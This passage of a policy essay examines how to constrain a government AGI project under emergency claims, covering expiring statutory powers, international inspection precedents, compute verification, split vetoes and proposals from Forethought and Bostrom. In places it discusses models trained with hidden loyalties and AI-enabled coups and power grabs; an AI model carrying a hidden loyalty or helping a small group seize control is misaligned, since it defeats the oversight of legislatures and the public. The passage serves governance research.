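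Cole's objection is mainly about detention. Tribe and Gudridge's objection applies more strongly to an AGI project than to terrorism, because a government that has built a powerful system during an emergency can't easily return to its earlier position.

In an AGI project, the escalator would make it harder for a small group to keep exclusive use of the best models with the help of a loyal majority. A party rarely holds 60% of both houses, so the president would normally need support from the opposition by the second vote. However, the danger Ackerman had in mind was a panic after an attack, which tends to pass, while a foreign rival could be just as threatening in the eighth month as in the first.

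### Evidence from other countries

Most of the argument about emergency powers relies on a few famous cases, but the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared constitutions across the world, about nine in ten of which contain emergency provisions. They measure how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains.

*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. The effect was larger where declaring an emergency was easier. This result was unexpected, and the explanation the paper treats as most plausible is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen their own position.

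This is a correlation, and countries that write generous emergency clauses may differ in other ways that increase deaths, such as having weaker hospitals or more corrupt officials. Constitutional texts also don't always match practice. An earthquake is also a poor model for a race to build AGI, because no government can use an earthquake to get ahead of a rival.

The study nevertheless weakens the common assumption that limits on the executive protect liberty but reduce safety, because the countries with the fewest limits did not have fewer deaths. It provides little evidence about time limits in particular, since it does not separate the effect of an end date from the effect of requiring the legislature to approve the emergency. The history of the National Emergencies Act suggests that the approval matters more.

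### How much AI changes between votes

Legislatures chose most of these intervals for subjects that change more slowly than AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, they will grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months.

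| Time between decisions | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Emergency surveillance under FISA | 1.05-fold |
| 30 days | Approval under the Article One Act | 1.2-fold |
| 45 days | Renewals of STELLARWIND | 1.3-fold |
| 2 months | Each step of Ackerman's escalator | 1.5-fold |
| 6 months | Reviews that the National Emergencies Act requires of Congress | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | Renewals under the same act | 10-fold |
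| 2 years | The 2024 renewal of Section 702 | 100-fold |

The best public models can now complete some tasks that take a person 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. At the current growth rate, that figure would reach about 270 hours in a year, or close to seven working weeks. If members of Congress granted a one-year power over today's models, it would cover these more capable models by the time it came up for renewal. In practice, Congress would have approved a power over models its members had never seen.

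A time horizon doesn't measure danger directly, and its growth could speed up or slow down. A secret project's models might also be ahead of the public ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact doubling time. If it were six months, the time horizon would still grow fourfold in a year.

Ackerman's two-month steps fit this pace fairly well. The 80% threshold would first apply six months after Congress's first approval. The time horizon would have roughly tripled by then, so Congress would hold the strictest vote when the system was much more capable. For an AGI project, this growth in capability is a better reason to require rising majorities than the fading of panic.

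Short renewal intervals are not enough by themselves. Bush renewed STELLARWIND about every 45 days, and the people who prepared each renewal were looking for reasons to continue. If Congress had to vote frequently, members could likewise come to approve routine resolutions they hadn't read. Frequent votes also take time that a legislature doesn't have. Congress has mostly ignored its duty to reconsider each national emergency every six months, which would require around 100 reviews a year with about 50 emergencies in force.

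A statute could avoid some unnecessary renewal votes by tying the end date to technical progress as well as the calendar. A project's authority might end after 60 days or when effective compute doubles, whichever comes first, with a longer limit while training is paused. Because the end date would then depend partly on the project's own estimate of effective compute, someone outside the project would have to check that estimate.

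### What is left to switch off

Officials can stop listening when surveillance powers expire, but a model still exists after the power to train it expires. Ending the power prevents the next training run and can make further use of the model illegal, but the model remains on the project's computers, where anyone with access can turn it back on.

Congress could order the project to delete the weights. In a civilian precedent from 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. Deletion is harder to confirm in a secret programme, where an outsider would need to know how many copies had existed. Deletion would also destroy evidence that an inspector or prosecutor would want to examine if they suspected that someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the model. Keeping one sealed copy under outside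 control would preserve the evidence, but that copy could be stolen.

Other results would outlast the weights. Engineers would remember which methods worked, and the project might have used the model to write software, design chips or produce training data for its successor. When an application is refused, FISA restricts use of the information collected as well as ending the surveillance. An AGI statute could similarly forbid the project to train a new model on the output of one whose authority had expired. This rule would be hard to enforce a few months later, when the output had spread through millions of lines of code.

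Some uses of emergency powers cannot be undone when the powers expire, such as a break-in at a rival's military network or a purge in which officials used the model to identify their opponents. Time limits are therefore a weak safeguard against the worst single acts, which need consent in advance.

Time limits are better at stopping an arrangement from becoming permanent. Exclusive access to a model, a waiver of its safeguards, control over a private company's data centres and the diversion of computing hardware from other users all continue over time, so ending them has an immediate effect. Each could have its own end date, so that Congress could drop one without shutting down the rest. Section 702's supporters have argued that losing the whole programme would be dangerous, and that prospect makes members reluctant to vote against renewal.

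The transition rules should also be drafted more carefully than those in Section 702. Work under way on the expiry date should have days to wind down, not nine months. No permission granted shortly before that date should last beyond it, because officials will otherwise ask for their longest permissions in the final week.

By then the project will also be harder to vote against. Its model may be finding foreign hackers and writing part of the daily briefing, its contractors will employ people in many congressional districts, and the president can claim that switching the model off would leave the country exposed. That may even be true, because the agencies will have had months to come to rely on it. Requiring a tested alternative to be kept ready, such as an older model that the board has already approved, would give members something to fall back on if they voted no.

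## Inspection by other countries

A president can pressure members of Congress to renew an AGI project's powers, but has much less influence over an inspector who works for an international organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, appoints and pays its own inspectors. A government under inspection cannot dismiss them or abolish their posts, though it can refuse to let them in.

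This independence has limits. A state can object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced ones assigned to it, which is close to revoking a clearance. A powerful state can also try to remove the person in charge. In April 2002 the United States organised a vote that removed José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. But the United States needed the votes of dozens of other governments to remove him, whereas a president can dismiss an American board member alone.

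### From declaration to report

An inspection starts with the state declaring its nuclear material and describing the plants that hold it. Inspectors then visit to compare the declaration with what is there. Most visits are to declared sites, but states that have accepted a stricter protocol must open other places too, often at 24 hours' notice. The inspectors count and weigh items, check seals and camera recordings, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal what a plant has handled. They work with a clear unit, eight kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough for a bomb. The agency aims to notice the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

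If the measurements don't match the declaration, the agency asks for an explanation and can request a special inspection of further sites, but it can't force the state to let inspectors in. If the agency is still not satisfied, its board of 35 governments can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

Inspection rules are less strict for the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. The United States accepts inspections voluntarily, and its agreement excludes activities with direct national security significance. An AGI treaty with the same exclusion would exempt the AGI project it was meant to cover.

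### When inspectors met a security claim

#### North Korea, 1993

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite pictures showed two places that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

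The board looked at the satellite pictures and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, before the deadline, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's alleged bias. The board reported the breach to the Security Council, which only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its departure one day before it took effect, and a 1994 deal with the United States postponed the special inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

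#### Iran since June 2025

Iran has kept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant the day before the bombing began, and that the agency has still not verified exactly where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant. The agency's only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

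Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran cited security as its reason, telling the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

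The claim has some substance. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear sites, and an inspector's report of what survived could help an attacker choose the next targets. The claim is also very convenient for a government with something to hide, and outsiders can't tell which motive matters more. A government running an AGI project could make the same claim about a list of its data centres, particularly if a rival had threatened to attack them.

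#### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most ambitious rules for overcoming secrecy. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any place in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council of 41 governments vote within 12 hours to stop the request as abusive. The host must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

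Once inside, the team works under "managed access". The host may cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings to visit instead of seeing them all, and may limit chemical analysis to testing whether a banned substance is present. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' suspicion in another way.

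No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser who turned out to be wrong would look foolish and might face a request in return. Four and a half days is also long enough to clean up a small site, and more than long enough to copy a model's weights onto a few drives and erase the original. In the United States, a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exemption.

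#### New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces 18 times a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. They could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear really was non-nuclear.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. The treaty did not provide for suspension. The United States called the step invalid, then stopped sharing much of its own data. New START expired on 5 February 2026,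 nearly six years after the last inspection.

### Leaving to protect "supreme interests"

Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give notice and normally has to identify the events, but no court or council has to agree.

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
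| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in August 2019 |
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993 and left in 2003 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | No withdrawals |
| New START | 3 months | Russia suspended the treaty without using the clause |

In 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days before it suspended its first withdrawal.

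A notice period gives other states time to negotiate and prepare, and the treaty's duties continue until the period ends. But three months is short for AI, because the time horizons of AI models would rise about 1.8-fold in that time at the growth rate METR reported. An AGI treaty could make the notice period more useful by freezing large training runs as soon as a state gives notice and by letting inspectors make a final count before the state leaves.

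American law would probably not stop a president from ending an inspection treaty alone. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. In Goldwater v. Carter (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to end treaties, and presidents have continued to end them on their own.

### What inspectors could check in an AGI project

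Nuclear inspectors track material that is scarce and leaves physical traces. Model weights are a file that can be copied without leaving such traces, so an AGI inspector would have to track the hardware, which is expensive, comes from a few factories and uses a lot of electricity.

Forethought's draft treaty for an international project would restrict training runs above 10^27 operations. An H100-type chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach that threshold. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. A site that size would be visible in satellite images and in the grid's power use, though it could be hard to distinguish from ordinary data centres. Newer chips and better algorithms reduce the space and power needed every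 year.

| Method | What it can show | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Chip counts and serial numbers | How much computing power a site has | Possible now |
| Power meters | How hard the site is working | Possible now |
| Seals and cameras | That idle chips stay idle | Possible now, borrowed from nuclear inspection |
| Signed reports from the chip | Which software it is running | On sale, but unproven against a state that owns the building |
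| Checks on records of training | That a declared run really happened as described | Research |
| Chips that enforce limits themselves | That a forbidden run cannot start | Research |

The first four reveal nothing about the weights and little about the model or who is using it. Inspectors cannot tell from a power meter whether the electricity is being used to train a model or to run many copies of an existing one.

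Checking the training itself is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save evidence of the weights they are working on, without disclosing the weights themselves. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for the saved evidence, and the inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check that the results match.

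Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. If a secret run used a fraction *p* of the chips and inspectors checked *n* of them at random, they would miss it with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sample of 300 would catch a run that used 1% of the chips about 95% of the time, if the logs had not been falsified and the inspectors knew about every chip. Repeating part of a run requires loading real weights onto a machine that both sides trust.

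Nuclear experts have worked on the same problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could measure a plutonium weapon part behind an "information barrier" and display only a red or green light. It worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put it into service. Each side feared that the other might have tampered with the device, either to leak secrets or to show green regardless of what was inside. Inspectors testing an AI model for dangerous abilities would face a further difficulty, because they would also need to keep their test questions secret from the project.

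The harder task is to show that no secret site exists. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a rival needs confidence in the systems it knows about and confidence that there are no others. Confirming that there are no others may require tracking most of a country's computing power. If a country had ten million advanced chips and its records were off by 1%, 100,000 could be missing, enough for the 290-day run described above. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate that chips with flexible built-in limits could need several years of development. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the AGI project itself pay for a team to develop verification methods. This makes sense because a government can't offer inspections until someone has worked out how to do them.

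### Forethought's shared project

Inspectors are less likely to be refused access to an AGI project if their governments own part of it. Forethought proposes an international project modelled on Intelsat, which several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training leading models outside it.

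Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

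Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they had verifiably stayed below the training limit and had not attacked members. Those in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. Verifying that countries had stayed below the limit would require an inspectorate, which the draft treaty barely describes.

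#### If the leading state claims an emergency

Suppose the American president told the other founders that a rival was weeks away from AGI. The draft treaty has no emergency procedure, so the ordinary rules would apply. Starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve one with its 52% of the vote. It could probably also approve using a model inside the project, though it is unclear whether that counts as deployment. Both would have to comply with a safety policy that needs two-thirds support.

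The two-thirds rule is also weaker than it looks, because the United States could meet the threshold alone. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5%. The only check left would then be the consent of six founders, which the proposal requires but the draft treaty meant to implement it omits.

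If the United States ignored the votes, the other founders would need physical means of stopping it, and half the data centres would be on American soil. Under the proposal, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold a piece of the encrypted weights, with six pieces needed to unlock them. The draft treaty also omits the switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Even if the others destroyed theirs, an American president would still have the American half. Split weights are also vulnerable, because a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the machines then may be able to keep a copy.

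The draft has no exit clause either. Under the general law of treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give 12 months' notice. A president who believed the country's survival was at stake would probably not wait that long.

#### For and against

The best argument for the project is that other democracies would demand checks for their own protection, whatever the American president wanted. A group of allies would also have more chips and money than one country, and so a bigger lead, which it could use to slow down. The allies have some bargaining power, because nearly all advanced chips are made with Dutch machines and Japanese materials. But that power works slowly, since cutting off supplies would not affect chips already running.

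Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The American participant began with about 61% of the votes, and permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. But no country could have used a satellite network to dominate the others, so the United States gave up much less than it would by sharing AGI.

Forethought admits that its short list of founders for the project is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. China may invest but cannot be a founder, and it could well prefer to race. A monopoly would also put all the danger in one place and leave countries that oppose it with no other supplier. The author has become more hesitant about the project since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI do what its developers intend.

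### Showing a rival that a state is holding back

A rival left outside such a project might consider attacking before the project succeeds. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they have less reason to start a war. They call this strategy restraint and claim only that it deserves comparison with others.

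Governments can easily make promises they don't intend to keep, so the paper looks for signals that require a sacrifice. But an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to look harmless until it is ready to act, so money already spent proves little about its intentions. A signal has to ensure that the government would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise, and if AI brings overwhelming power, the gain could be enormous. Intentions can also change with the next election.

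Inspection can't solve that last problem, because it shows what a project has, not what a future president will do with it. A more promising idea is to keep a large number of American chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American users would work on them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. For an AGI project, this would also act as a default rule against an emergency claim, because the president could not order the host to leave the machines on. But the host could also get at the model weights, and Patell and Guest regard the whole scheme as speculative.

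They also suggest barring the Pentagon from using waived special access programmes for weapons derived from AI, so that more than a handful of members of Congress would know about them. Even this rule could backfire, because announcing it might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

### What Paris and Bridgetown commit anyone to

The international agreements of late 2026 fall far short of this. The Paris Call of 9 November, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating leading models, publication of non-sensitive results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. Developers commit to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut models down.

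The shutdown promise is the most useful one for an AGI project because it also covers training and internal use. But nobody gains a right to enter a data centre. The signers agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with reporting incidents. They leave the supervision of developers to national authorities, so a government that ran its own project would be supervising itself.

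Reports differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later, President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were on neither list. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

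On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Guterres wants it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)), but he leaves office at the end of December and his call is not binding. In September he said that voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). That is a good argument for inspection, but no government has yet offered to open an AGI project to inspectors.

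### Does inspection fail openly?

Supporters of foreign inspection can argue that if a government turns inspectors away, other governments at least know about it, whereas a president can silence a domestic board without anyone outside noticing.

North Korea, Iran and Russia all fit this description. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). At an IAEA board meeting the following month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). By contrast, the public did not learn of STELLARWIND's warrantless interception for four years.

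A country's refusal to admit inspectors is visible only if someone has asked to see the right place. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it at the same complex. Challenge inspections have also failed without any visible refusal, because states that had suspicions never requested one.

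Openness also depends on which countries inspect. The IAEA's reports on Iran are confidential, but their contents come out because some of the governments that receive them want the public to know. Close allies may prefer to keep problems quiet. British intelligence worked with the NSA on mass surveillance for years before Edward Snowden told the public. If an American AGI project shut out British and Australian inspectors, their governments might complain only in private, so at least one inspecting country should have a reason to object publicly.

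Publicity did not get inspectors back into the sites in North Korea or Iran, and a refusal to admit inspectors might alarm a rival enough to make it attack. Refusals are clearest when inspectors regularly visit known sites, because a missed visit is evident without anyone making an accusation. A treaty could require the inspectorate to announce any missed visit within a day, and could fix the consequences in advance. For example, suppliers might stop delivering chips to the country, and hosts abroad might cut off its remote access to their chips, until it readmitted the inspectors. Other states would then have a much less drastic response to a refusal than bombing the site.

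## Splitting the veto among several independent holders

Foreign inspectors can publicize a refusal, but they can't stop a training run. Another approach is to give several people or institutions, called veto holders, the power to withhold something the project needs. If the holders answer to different authorities, a president who claims an emergency has to persuade most or all of them, instead of one board whose members he can dismiss.

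Project staff can refuse to do the work, though they depend on the project for pay and clearances. Companies own chips, data centres and often the models, and they answer to investors and customers. Congress answers to voters and controls the money. Federal judges serve for life but can act only when somebody brings a case. Allied governments answer to their own voters, and a few control machines and materials that chipmakers need.

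A president can put pressure on every veto holder, but in different ways. Threatening to revoke a security clearance works on an engineer but not on the Dutch government. Pressing all the holders at once takes time and is hard to hide. But one frightening story might persuade them all not to use their veto.

### Ordering a launch and carrying it out

A holder may control a decision, because the law requires its consent, or the means, because nobody can physically act without it. American nuclear weapons show how much these two kinds of control can differ.

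The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He would normally confer with advisers, but no law requires the defense secretary, the vice president or Congress to agree. Officers at the Pentagon check that the order comes from the president and pass it on.

Carrying out the order takes more people. In an underground control centre for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Five such centres share control of a squadron's missiles. According to published descriptions, an immediate launch needs a command from two of them. A command from only one starts a timer, and another crew can cancel the launch before the timer runs out.

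These rules guard against a rogue officer but not against a mistaken president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Missile crews control the launch, but the Air Force trains them not to use that control to act on their own judgment of the president's decision.

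James Schlesinger, the defense secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from President Nixon, who was about to resign. Historians have found no written record of the instruction, and he had no clear legal power to insist on it.

The Justice Department had the opposite problem in March 2004, when its lawyers judged STELLARWIND unlawful and refused to sign, but the NSA's equipment kept running without them. A veto holder in an AGI project would need a legal right to refuse, control of something the project can't operate without, and enough information to know when to refuse.

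### Splitting a key

Cryptography offers one way to give several holders control of the means. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among five people so that any three can recover it and any two learn nothing. A computer picks a random curve of the form *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the secret, and gives each person one point on it. Three points fix the curve and so reveal *s*. Two points fit a curve for every possible value of *s*. (In practice the sums use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

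Newer methods let the holders jointly approve a request without assembling the full key. A data centre could block any training run above a set size without their approval. But the data centre's owner can try to bypass this check, and chips that enforce such limits against their owner are still at the research stage.

Independent holders may also give up their keys when the emergency is real. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, uses a similar arrangement to protect the address system's master key. It uses the master key at a ceremony about every three months, which normally requires at least three of seven outside volunteers. They hold the keys to the boxes where ICANN stores the smartcards it needs. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so some mailed their keys to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. ICANN also used that ceremony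 to sign enough material for nine months instead of three.

The volunteers handed their keys to the organisation they were there to check, and it tripled how long its own permission lasted. Nobody abused the arrangement, and failing to sign could have disrupted much of the internet, but the managers of an AGI project would probably ask for the same thing.

### The arithmetic of several vetoes

If each of *n* holders yields to a false emergency claim with probability *q*, and they decide independently, all of them yield with probability *q*^*n*. Four holders who each yield half the time would together approve about 6% of false claims.

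Independence is a strong assumption. If the same fear leads all four holders to approve in 30% of cases, and they decide separately in the rest, all four will approve in about 34% of cases (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0625). Adding holders barely helps, because even ten would all approve in just over 30% of cases.

Holders also block justified actions by mistake. If each does so independently 5% of the time, four holders together would block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of justified actions, and ten would block about 40%.

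Using the same probabilities, the table compares unanimity with rules that let some of five holders approve a step over the others' objections.

| Consents needed | False claims approved if holders are independent | False claims approved with shared fear in 30% of cases | Justified actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 6% | 34% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 32% | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 43% | 2% |
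| 3 of 5 | 50% | 65% | 0.1% |

Three-of-five voting almost never blocks a justified action, but with holders this weak it is no better than a coin toss at stopping false claims. If each holder instead yields to a false claim only 20% of the time, three-of-five voting approves about 6% of false claims, or 34% with the shared fear. Those rates match the rates for four weak holders who must all agree, and the vote still blocks almost no justified actions. Giving holders better information therefore seems more useful than recruiting more of them.

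When the veto holders share the same fear, requiring all five to approve instead of four stops about 11 more of every 100 false claims, but also blocks about 20 more of every 100 justified actions. If true and false claims are equally common, unanimity is worth requiring only where a wrong approval does nearly twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. Wrongly giving three officials sole use of the best model could plausibly do that much harm, but wrongly lending a model extra processors for a weekend probably wouldn't.

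All these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how often a shared fear would lead every holder to consent. The three-of-five figures may also overstate the protection, because a president who needs only three consents will go to the three holders most likely to give them.

### Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration's claim that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons persuaded veto holders who answered to different voters. In October 2002 the US House authorised force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. The British House of Commons backed the war by 412 to 149 the following March. The claim was wrong, and both legislatures had relied on closely shared intelligence, some of it from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American officers question directly.

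Turkey's parliament was the exception. The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey and attack from the north. On 1 March 2003, 264 members voted in favour, 250 voted against and 19 abstained, leaving the motion three votes short of a majority of those present. The refusal was effective because the troops needed Turkish territory, but it did not stop the war because the army could still invade from Kuwait. Germany's government also opposed the war, but its objection did not delay the invasion because it let American forces keep using German airspace and their bases in Germany.

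Veto holders in an AGI project would need their own sources of information too, such as separate testing teams who can question the model and its engineers. Otherwise, they may all rely on the same briefing. The law would also have to cover every way the project could get around a veto, because locking one data centre achieves little if the project can rent another.

### Forethought's proposals for dispersing power

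In its paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties and tell them how the project uses its computing power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that legislators and judges need AI tools, training and technical staff of their own. A congressional committee with access to the project's best model could use it to look for flaws in the president's emergency claim. The committee could use the model through a secure terminal, without creating more copies that spies could steal.

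Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would affect only part of the force. It notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. No supplier should therefore provide enough systems to seize the capital, and the other suppliers' systems must be able to respond.

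Having several suppliers can also weaken a supplier's veto, because the government can replace a company that refuses if another can do the same job. Each company can stop the job only if all of them are needed. Buying from several companies therefore does little to protect the public if the government itself is disloyal, though it does protect the government from a disloyal supplier.

Forethought proposes rules that would bar government AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. The policy paper suggests requiring several people to authorise certain uses of autonomous weapons and restricting where the weapons can operate. Only a Pentagon directive now governs such weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. Logs of government AI use would count as federal records, and software would flag suspicious activity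 to a court or a congressional committee.

Another proposal is to train government AI to follow the law as well as its instructions. Forethought describes how this could fail if a military system learns to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. Secret legal opinions are another problem, because a model that accepted the Justice Department's reading of the law would have accepted John Yoo's opinions on STELLARWIND.

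#### Officials who could have refused

Forethought warns that AI could remove vetoes that no statute mentions, such as military commanders' ability to refuse orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused orders or stalled. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Forethought thinks the refusals probably prevented something much worse.

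Those officers held no formal veto, but their refusal mattered because the president needed people to carry out his orders. If AI takes over such jobs, fewer people can refuse, even though Congress never voted for that change. It may happen gradually, through ordinary decisions to save money. An AGI statute could reserve certain tasks for people who have the right to decline them. These could include loading a model's weights, changing its standing instructions or authorising force inside the country. This would slow those tasks somewhat. Forethought concedes that its rules could slow adoption, and says that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition.

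It also suggests that researchers at AI companies individually pledge not to support certain uses. Their skills are scarce, so their employers would have to listen. Their bargaining power would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes dispersing ownership of the companies that develop AGI. One or more companies would develop it under rules set by the host government, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares. He also calls for stronger corporate governance and for international agreements.

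The plan builds on existing companies and property law, so it could start sooner than a new international organisation. Foreigners who owned part of the company would gain from its success and have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. A president who seized the project would be taking property from pension funds, allied governments and perhaps millions of voters, all of whom would probably object.

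However, ownership gives most of them no veto. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large matters, but they do not approve training runs, and founders often keep control through special shares. The data centres would still be on the host government's territory, and Bostrom recognises that it might expropriate the owners. He looks for commitments that would make this less likely. A president who claimed an emergency could seize the computers first and argue about compensation for years. Influence would also depend on wealth, so people in poor countries would have very little.

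### Companies as veto holders in 2026

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models on a new military platform. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed.

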